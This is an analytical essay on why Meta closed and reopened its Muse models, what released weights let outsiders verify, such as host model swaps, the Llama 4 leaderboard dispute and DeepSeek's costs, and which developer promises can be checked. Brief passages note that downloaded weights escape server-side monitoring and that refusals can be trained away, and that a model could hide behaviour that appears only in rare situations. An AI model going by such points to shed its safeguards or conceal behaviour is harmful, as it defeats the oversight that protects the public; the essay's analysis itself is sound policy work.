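eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns when it declined to publish Muse Spark's weights. Meta later released test results that support this explanation. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, the company assessed the model as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before it added safeguards, and as "moderate or lower" risk afterwards. Its rules allow a launch only at the lower level.

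Some of those safeguards work only on Meta's servers. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over long periods. A person running a downloaded copy would escape the monitoring and could train away the refusals. So by its own standards, Meta had good reason not to publish Muse Spark's weights in April.

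The same report contains evidence that releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added less danger than this suggests. Meta tested several models on the hardest steps in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation, while the best of three open models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. An attacker without access to Muse Spark could therefore already download something about as capable on two of the three measures. The risk of hacking wasn't a strong reason to withhold the weights either, since Meta rated it "moderate or lower" in April.

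Meta also promised to release a more dangerous successor, which concern about danger would have led it to keep closed. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in hacking as well as in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. A month later, it promised to publish the weights of version 1.2.

The safety concern may still have been sincere. Meta gave the open version extra safety training and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release, with a full evaluation to follow. The danger a release adds also depends on which other models are available. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July, so withholding a Meta model of similar ability would have protected people less than it did in April. But good free competitors also reduce the sales Meta would lose by releasing its own model. A careful company and a profit-seeking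 company could therefore both have closed the model in April and reopened it in autumn.

#### Llama 4's weak reception

Llama 4 drew mixed reviews and a dispute over its benchmark scores, which led Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's AI division, according to VentureBeat's *Goodbye, Llama*. This explains why Meta released nothing for a while and why different people were making the decisions when it resumed. It doesn't explain why the next model was closed, since a company whose last model disappointed people usually has more reason to release the next one's weights.

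The improvement in Meta's models fits its decision to close them better. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta believed Muse Spark had significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, developers generally prefer to close their AI models as quality rises, and Meta closed the first one it thought could compete. Meta had also spent billions of dollars on an overhaul, and it would have been awkward to offer investors another free model as the return.

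Zuckerberg later implied a more mundane reason, that the new team had first needed time to get "up and running". Releasing weights takes extra work, including safety training and support for other companies' hardware. Meta had nine months to build Muse Spark and may have left that work for later. This could plausibly explain a delay of a few months, but it doesn't explain why Meta has since kept Muse Wonder closed.

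### Why Meta opened up again

On August 10, 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight release in 16 months. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, the most permissive licence it had used for a language model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the developer Simon Willison welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

Meta gave up very little by releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 35 on its index (*Muse Glimmer*, 2026), compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Two Chinese models whose weights were already publicly available, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 27B, scored 36 and 38. Almost any platform company would have been willing to release Glimmer's weights.

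Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market. Releasing the weights that week would have meant giving away its flagship. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights were expected "in coming weeks". Meta released them 66 days later, on October 15.

By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer the flagship. Three days before it released the weights, Meta launched two stronger models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models", and offered them through its paid API. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) called the launch an important test of Meta's investments in AI. Meta kept its promise, but because of the delay it gave up much less by doing so. Meta presumably spent some of those 66 days on the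 extra safety training, so the order of the two launches doesn't prove that it planned it this way.

Chinese competition probably explains most of the change between April and October. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's release roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Customers who only wanted the best free model could already get a better one than Meta's from China, so Meta lost nothing by offering them another.

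But some customers avoid Chinese models, and Muse Spark Open was the best model they could download. Meta risked losing API sales to these customers, and its licence seems designed to limit the loss. The terms "allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that others must pay or negotiate. Chen (2026) noted the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta released Glimmer with almost no conditions, attached commercial terms to the more valuable Muse Spark Open, and kept Muse Wonder, the most valuable of the three, closed. A profit-seeking company would have done the same, but a company worried about misuse might also release its models in that order.

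Reopening had other benefits. Nolan thought Meta was trying to regain momentum and win political support, and Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to businesses that wanted lower running costs and more control. Kitson suggested that European law also played a part, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. The exemption can't have mattered much for Muse Spark Open, though. It is meant for truly open-source models and excludes any that pose systemic risks, so a very capable model with commercial restrictions is unlikely to qualify.

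### Meta's own account

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the day Glimmer came out. He argues that because people want different and often conflicting things, a single superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) could not serve everyone, however good its makers' intentions. He therefore thinks safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies use different AI systems that keep each other in check.

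He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would become fairer. He argues that the same is true of hacking, because widely available AI would help defenders find and repair weaknesses everywhere. He writes that the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves".

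The comparison with lawyers is weaker for biological weapons, because one attacker can do enormous harm even if everyone else has the same model. Zuckerberg accepts that this risk needs separate treatment, and proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster development of cures. He also says Meta should change its approach if harmful cases begin to appear, but that would be too late if the first case were a catastrophe.

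Meta's conduct fits this philosophy better than its critics usually admit. If the aim is to stop a few companies from dominating AI, Meta has to be a strong competitor itself, and it might not remain one if it gave away every advantage at once. Keeping a model closed while rebuilding the team, then publishing it once a successor is ready, could do more for the balance of power over ten years than publishing everything and falling behind. Meta also offers its models free in its apps, which reach far more people than weights that need two high-end desktops to run. Zuckerberg has made the argument about concentrated power since at least 2024, when it was less useful to Meta than it is now, and he and Wang did what they had said they would do in April.

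The argument doesn't settle whether Meta should publish weights. If offering a model through an app or an API is enough to show that a laboratory isn't keeping it for itself, Meta passes with Muse Wonder. But OpenAI and Anthropic also pass with most of their models, and Zuckerberg's contrast between Meta and its rivals largely disappears. If only published weights count, Meta is doing with Muse Wonder what Zuckerberg warned against. Kitson reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some" open-source models. These policies are reasonable, but they are much more cautious about openness than his 2024 letter, in which he called open source necessary for a positive AI future.

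Another passage of the essay helps explain the caution. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. He is discussing America's lead over China, but the same reasoning applies to a company's lead over its competitors, and publishing the newest weights would give that lead away.

Critics found the essay self-serving. PPC Land pointed out that it never mentions advertising, which pays for the computing it describes. In 2024, by contrast, Zuckerberg was open about how Meta's other income made releases affordable. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI, but argued that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.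 Lane's argument goes too far, because anyone can run, change and sell Glimmer without paying Meta, so its users benefit as well. His concern is more convincing as a warning about depending on one company for the next version.

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could make his safety reasons more credible, since he would no longer be the only judge of them. But he controls Meta through his shares, and the directors' role in releases is limited to safety, so they have no duty to publish a safe model that Meta would rather sell.

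### What Meta's record rules out

Meta's launch of a closed flagship twice in seven months suggests that open weights were not its overriding principle. But Meta had not abandoned openness in April, and its promises then were not just empty words to soften the news. It published a model that it was still selling and that was the best American open model by a wide margin.

Meta's existing API sales were too small to be the main reason for the closure, and danger alone can't explain why Meta opened a model after its predecessor's risk findings had become worse. An explanation that includes competition from free Chinese models fits the record better, whether Meta was thinking about lost sales, added danger or both.

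We can't yet tell whether Meta's leaders value wide access for its own sake. The answer depends largely on how many sincere companies would also have closed Muse Spark. Meta could easily afford to lose the API sales, which suggests that few would have. But the chemical and biological findings might well have stopped a sincere company from publishing, which suggests that more would have. The example of 300 companies can show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that 180 of the 200 insincere companies stop publishing, and that once good free alternatives exist, an older model is released by 90% of the sincere companies that stopped and 60% of the insincere ones that did.

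| Sincere companies that stop publishing | Chance that a company is sincere after it stops | Chance after it publishes an older model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 40 of 100 | 18% | 25% |
| 80 of 100 | 31% | 40% |

The chance that Meta was sincere started at 33%. An observer who dismisses the safety findings should now think Meta less likely to be sincere than in the Llama years, while one who takes them very seriously could think it slightly more likely. The October release should not have changed either observer's estimate much, because most companies, sincere or not, would publish an older model.

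If Meta published the weights of Muse Wonder before any other company offered an equally good open model, that would be much stronger evidence that Meta values access, because it would be giving up sales, data and a technical lead that it could have kept. If Meta kept Muse Wonder closed long after equally capable open models were available, lost sales and added danger would be weak reasons for doing so.

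## What released weights let outsiders check, and what they leave hidden

Meta's explanations of its releases are hard to test because they concern what its leaders were thinking. Developers also make claims about their models, such as how well they perform and how much they cost to run. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the right hardware can check many of these claims without trusting the developer.

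| Developer's claim | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|
| The model scores 80% on a test | Run the test again |
| It is cheap to run | Run it and measure the cost |
| It refuses dangerous requests | Try some, and see whether the refusals survive retraining |
| A hosting company serves this model | Compare the company's answers with those of a local copy |
| Training cost $6 million | Judge whether the figure is plausible for a model of that size |
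| Training did not use a rival's outputs | Look for resemblances, which can suggest copying but not prove it |
| Safety tests found no serious danger | Run new tests, without seeing the developer's own |
| The developer has no stronger model | Nothing |
| The developer published it for everyone's benefit | Nothing |

### Claims that a download can settle

Outsiders test closed models too, through their APIs. But a tester who runs released weights has a fixed copy that the developer can't adjust between tests, and the developer never sees the questions. Other people can repeat the test on the same file years later, even if the developer has stopped offering the model.

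For example, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports a test by Fiction.live in which models answer questions about long, complicated stories. At 120,000 tokens, Scout answered only 15.6% correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly.

Repeating a test still takes judgement. Artificial Analysis first gave Scout 36 points on its index, then raised the score to 43, using the same weights, after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

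Released weights also make running costs easier to judge. A closed developer might be charging less than its costs to win customers. Once DeepSeek published R1, any company could rent chips and offer the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that chip rental costs therefore limit its price. If several unrelated hosts keep selling a model cheaply, it is probably cheap to run.

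Released weights let outsiders partly check a developer's safety claims. The release of gpt-oss gave outside researchers and attackers the same access to the model. Researchers can retrain it as an attacker might and compare their results with OpenAI's own test, which they could not do for a closed model without the company's help.

### Is the hosted model the published one?

Most people who use a large open-weight model rent it from a host and can't see what the host is running. A host might quantize the weights (store them less precisely) or replace the model with a cheaper one to save money.

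*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether a host is running the published weights. The tester runs the weights on 25 prompts, collects ten answers to each, and then collects ten answers to each from the host. Two copies of the same model will give different answers because models pick their words partly at random. The test therefore measures whether the host's answers differ from the tester's more than the answers within each set differ from one another.

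The test compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same character. Suppose two answers from the tester's copy match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the host, but an answer from the tester's copy and one from the host match at only 24%. The test adds the two within-group figures and subtracts twice the between-group figure, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If the host and the tester were running the same model, the result would be close to zero. To find out how far from zero it could get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the published weights. The test flags the host if the host's result is larger than almost all of these.

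In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. Each test cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

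A flag doesn't prove that a host cheated. *DiFR* (2025), which audited hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by another method, warns that harmless choices, such as formatting the conversation differently, can make a model look degraded. A hidden instruction that the host adds to every request can have the same effect. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) cites research in which such instructions made Gao and colleagues' test reject genuine models 67% of the time.

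Parikh instead tries to identify which model is answering. The method uses 96 prompts that each ask for a single word, such as "Name a smell", and compares the answers with those of 94 known models. Most models give similar answers, but each has its own pattern, and 40 answers are enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time.

In October 2026 Parikh applied this to 96 services on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. It usually identified itself as Gemma when Parikh asked its name. It also billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma's hosts, while Llama's hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts, and within a week OpenRouter no longer listed the service. Another mismatch probably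 came from a setting that turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Parikh could not explain the remaining two, one of which was the developer's own service.

A host that swaps models on only some requests is harder to catch. In the main comparison in *API-TAIL* (2026), a host replaced the model on 10% of 200 requests. Adapted versions of older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never caught the swap after they were adjusted to tolerate honest differences in settings. API-TAIL uses the published weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then corrects for anything that shifts all the answers together and counts those that are still too surprising. It caught the 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 setups tested. It never caught the swap in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the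 same model.

Developers have their own reasons to want these checks. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its Kimi models, and published a set of tests that customers can run. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that customers who can't tell a weak model from a badly hosted one will lose trust in open models. Moonshot also benefits directly, because customers who think other hosts are unreliable turn to its own API. But the concern is legitimate, so one host's poor results are weak evidence against the developer.

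All these methods need a reference, which the published file provides for an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model can test whether the service has changed since last month, but has no independent copy that shows what the service should be.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the Maverick model with a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a site where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

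The wording was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first thought the ranking belonged to the released model, then corrected himself. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* credits attentive testers with spotting the difference between the ranked model and the released one.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder, the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. It also changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters.

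The drop from second to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. Neighbouring models on the list often had almost the same score, and some widely used Claude models ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. The released version ranked 15th of 101 models at release on the broader index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Maverick was a respectable model, but Meta had advertised it with the score of a version that voters liked much more.

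Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and he blamed the models' uneven quality on hosts that were still setting them up. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

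LMArena's practices had made this easier. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained about how LMArena treated Cohere's models. But LMArena's statement about Llama 4 supports their broader point that a listed model could differ from the public one.

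The download gave LMArena a copy that Meta no longer controlled. With a closed model, LMArena could have tested the public API, but the developer could have switched the API to the experimental version before anyone compared the two. The prospect of outside checks didn't keep Meta's advertising accurate. Meta must have known that people would compare the published Maverick with its advertised score, and it used the score anyway. But the checks did expose the gap within days.

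### DeepSeek's training costs

A weights file doesn't record what the developer spent on it. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it put the cost of training at $5.576 million, a figure that later alarmed investors in chip companies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips, data or staff.

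DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It first disclosed the cost of this training in September 2025, reporting about $294,000 in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* are easy to misread, because making R1 for that sum required already having V3. Adding the figure for V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

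Many people doubted these numbers. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. These estimates probably cover different expenses. An analyst who includes the price of the chips and years of research will get a much larger number than DeepSeek did, and both could be right. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia's A100 chips, and had used them for early experiments with smaller models. Such experiments can cost a lot without being included in the price of the final run.

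The computing DeepSeek reported for the final run seems plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated it from the model's size, which anyone can read from the weights, and a common rule of thumb for how much text a model of that size needs. Its estimate was about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. The dollar estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because the paper assumed a lower price for computing. This is good evidence that a company could have trained V3 with the computing DeepSeek reported, but it can't show that DeepSeek did, since a developer can train for much longer than the rule suggests or discard several failed runs before the one it reports.

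### Data, tests and models that stay private

Training data is even harder to reconstruct than training costs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek says R1's success did not depend on training it on rivals' outputs. Outsiders can't confirm this from R1's weights. If R1's answers resemble those of a rival's model, DeepSeek might have trained R1 on that model's outputs deliberately, or the training data might have included outputs that other people had posted online.

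Parikh ran into a similar problem with Palmyra X5, whose developer, Writer, has not named a base model. Palmyra's one-word answers and those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. This makes a connection more likely, but Parikh says it doesn't prove that one model came from the other.

Outsiders also can't see which safety tests a developer ran, or what it knew when it decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework, though the framework didn't promise such disclosures. Outsiders could test Llama 4 for dangerous abilities, but they could not learn whether Meta had already found any. A regulator judging a developer's character would care a great deal whether the developer missed a danger or found and ignored it.

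A release also doesn't show what the developer has kept private. Willison's account of the Llama 4 launch describes Behemoth, an unreleased model with 2 trillion parameters that Meta had used to train Scout and Maverick. People who downloaded the smaller models knew about Behemoth because Meta chose to mention it. A developer that says nothing could publish a model that looks like its best while keeping a much stronger one.

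Outsiders can find hidden behaviour in a published model, but they can't rule it out. The model might behave well in every test but differently in some rare situation, either because the developer intended this or because nobody noticed. Testers can't try every prompt. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10<sup>51</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens. Researchers can also study the weights directly, but they can't yet work out from them everything a model will do.

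### Proving how a model was made

Outsiders would not have to trust developers as much if developers could prove how they trained their models. In one proposed method, called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights during training and records the data and settings used between copies. An auditor then picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training in each, and checks that it leads to the next saved copy. This costs far less than repeating the whole run. For V3, repeating 1% of the training would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or $56,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

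The copies won't match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results when the hardware is different or busy. Parikh cites an experiment in which a model with its deliberate randomness turned off gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts. In training, small differences build up, so the auditor has to accept a near match. A dishonest developer could try to use that leeway to pass off an invented log as a real one.

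The auditor also needs the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. A developer could show the auditor its data privately, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

Cryptographers have worked on ways to prove, without revealing the private data involved, that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Such proofs have been extremely slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Newer methods may well be faster, but training a large language model takes vastly more computation than making one such prediction.

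Even a perfect training log would not settle every dispute. An auditor could have used one to confirm DeepSeek's claim of 2.788 million chip-hours, but not to find out what the company spent on research and abandoned runs. The auditor would also see every document used to train R1, but might not be able to tell whether a person or a rival's model had written it.

Weights, with or without such proofs, are much better evidence of what a developer built than of why the developer published them. If a public-minded developer and a model seller published identical files, every test would give the same result for both, so no test could help an observer tell the developers apart.

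Tests can still help indirectly, by showing how much a developer gave away. An observer who thought Meta had published the second-best chatbot in the world would have overestimated what the release cost Meta. If a developer might be either public-minded or a model seller, as in the first worked example, a release that costs 12 raises the probability that the developer is public-minded to 1. If outside tests then show that the model was less valuable and the release cost only 4, that probability should fall to 0.4.

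## Which promises by developers can be verified

Outside tests of a published model can't show what its developer will do with the next one. For that, outsiders depend largely on promises.

A signal gives observers evidence about a developer's goals, while a commitment limits what the developer can do later, whether or not observers learn anything from it. Policy writers often treat the two as the same. CSET, for example, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender would suffer a loss if it backed down, which describes a commitment. The difference matters for weight releases because a developer can't take back weights it has published but remains free to withhold those of its next model.

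### Promises that are attractive to make and costly to keep

A developer usually makes a promise when it needs something, such as recruits or attention, and has to keep the promise later, when it may need them less. The seller in Farrell and Gallini's model has the same problem with its second-year price.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to publish its next model. Making the promise gains it 6 immediately. The next model is equally likely to trail its competitors, in which case the developer loses 2 by publishing, or to lead them, in which case it loses 12. As in the earlier examples, a public-minded developer gains 5 from wide access and a model seller gains nothing. Each developer's choice depends on how much it would lose by breaking its promise.

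| Loss from breaking the promise | Who makes the promise | Who publishes a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both types | Neither |
| 8 | Both types | Public-minded developers |
| 13 | Public-minded developers | Public-minded developers |

When the loss from breaking a promise is 5, even a public-minded developer breaks its promise if the model turns out to lead, because publishing would lower its payoff by 12 − 5 = 7, which is more than the loss. When the loss is 8, every developer still makes the promise, so observers learn nothing until a leading model arrives and only the public-minded developers publish. When the loss is 13, a seller would keep the promise if it made one, but it doesn't make one because keeping it would lower its payoff by 7 on average, more than the 6 it gains from promising.

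A promise can also bind a developer without revealing its type. If making the promise were worth 10 instead of 6, and the penalty for breaking it were still 13, sellers would also make the promise and keep it. Observers would learn nothing about a developer's goals from the promise, but customers would get the model.

The loss deters a developer from breaking a promise only if somebody would notice. So to judge a promise, an outsider needs to know what event would show that the developer had broken it, who would see it, and what would happen to the developer afterwards.

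### Promises to be open

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, as Björkegren recounts. It released its first language model, GPT-1, openly. It released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse, and kept GPT-3 and most later models closed.

An outsider would have struggled to tell when OpenAI broke its promise to encourage its researchers to publish. A company can encourage publication and still withhold a particular model. The promise also didn't specify a model or date, so no single event could show that OpenAI had broken it.

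OpenAI's founders did not expect the openness to last. In January 2016, less than a month after the founding announcement, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and others that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He considered sharing the science the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding principles.

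The email shows that OpenAI didn't invent its reasons for secrecy once it had a product to sell, which counts in the company's favor. But it also shows why recruits should have been wary. The public statement they saw set no end date for openness, while the founders privately expected openness to end and valued it partly because it attracted recruits.

Musk could at least sue OpenAI, since he had given the young nonprofit tens of millions of dollars. A researcher who joined because of the 2015 statement probably had no contract that mentioned it. Musk's suit was mainly about OpenAI's turn from a charity towards profit, so it did not clearly test whether anyone could enforce the promise to share.

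Musk's AI company, xAI, made a narrower promise. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that it would open-source Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature and stable, probably within a few months. Because xAI decides whether a model is "mature and stable", a delay would be hard to call a breach. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 on August 23, about six months after the promise. Musk said the same day that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which gave outsiders a rough deadline of February 2026 to check. Both promises covered models that xAI had already replaced or expected to replace, so the company would give up little by keeping them.

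When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it promised to release the model's weights publicly. The model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, and anyone could check that it had kept its promise by looking for the file.

Moonshot deserves credit for keeping its promise to release the weights of a model as good as K3, but its incentives had little time to change in the eleven days between promise and release. Its servers were also full, so it had fewer sales to lose. The promise didn't cover licence terms, and customers who expected terms like K2's got a stricter licence. Meta took 66 days to keep its August 2026 promise, and by then it had launched stronger models that it kept closed.

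A promise with a near date is easy to check, but it reveals little about the developer because it is likely to be kept. A promise that covers many years would reveal more if the developer kept it even when that required a large sacrifice, but it is usually too vague to enforce.

### Promises about conduct, from the most visible to the least

Developers also make promises about who controls them, how they handle danger and what they spend on safety. These promises affect whether a regulator should trust a developer to release weights, and most are harder to check than a promise to publish the weights.

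| Promise | What would show a breach | Who could see it | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a named model by a date | No file on that date | Anyone | Reputation, and perhaps customers |
| Keep to governance terms in a securities filing | Board elections or decisions that don't follow the terms | Investors, regulators and courts | Lawsuits; nothing if the company changes the terms lawfully |
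| Follow a published safety framework | A launch without the required tests or safeguards | Staff and evaluators; anyone can see changes to the text | Fines under California law; otherwise mostly criticism |
| Allow outside review | No review, or one with important parts removed | The reviewers, and the public if they may say so | Criticism |
| Honour the 2023 White House commitments | No sign of the promised action | Staff; researchers can look for published evidence | No set penalty |
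| Spend a share of computing power on safety | Internal usage records | Staff | Embarrassment if staff speak out |

#### Governance terms

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the main terms of the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, before it sold shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. They lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

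Outsiders can rely on a prospectus's description of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust more than on a blog post. Under US law, investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, and a listed company has to disclose changes to its charter. But Anthropic told investors that the trust's power can be amended, so weakening it later by the proper procedure would not break a promise to them.

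The terms also determine only who makes decisions. A board elected by the trust could publish every future model, keep them all closed or stop building them, and the prospectus would still be accurate.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the founders' vote. Keeping this pledge would therefore be good evidence that they don't mainly want personal wealth, but almost no evidence of whether they would give up control of the company.

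#### Safety frameworks

Anyone can read Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and compare its versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more about its models. But an outsider checking whether the company has kept its word has to find out which version applied at the time.

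In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

This is close to the first row of the example above, where a developer loses 5 by breaking a promise. Promising to stop required little sacrifice while dangerous models seemed far away, but keeping the promise would have required the most once the models were valuable and competitors were close behind. A company that cared only about profit would have dropped the promise, and a sincere company might also have dropped it if it thought stopping alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. The change is therefore strong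 evidence that the original promise didn't bind Anthropic, but only weak evidence about the company's goals.

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as strict filters on biology questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Amodei himself points out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Even if all of them were sincere, they wouldn't address Calvin's complaint about the RSP. Amodei offers them as signals of what the company values, while Calvin wants commitments that would hold if its values or leaders changed.

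California's SB 53 provides a little of what Calvin wants. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, although a public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more.

Making promises legally enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP. Calvin calls it weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defends this too as a matter of flexibility. A cautious lawyer would probably advise any developer to keep ambitious goals out of a document that a court can enforce.

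#### Outside review

Evaluators can see things the public can't, but what they can establish depends on what the developer shows them and lets them publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, using API access and a small amount of extra information from the company. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR needed harder tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities, but still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

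A test like this measures what a model can do, not whether the company's safeguards work or its staff follow its rules. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. So an evaluator with no formal power can still get a company to revise its argument.

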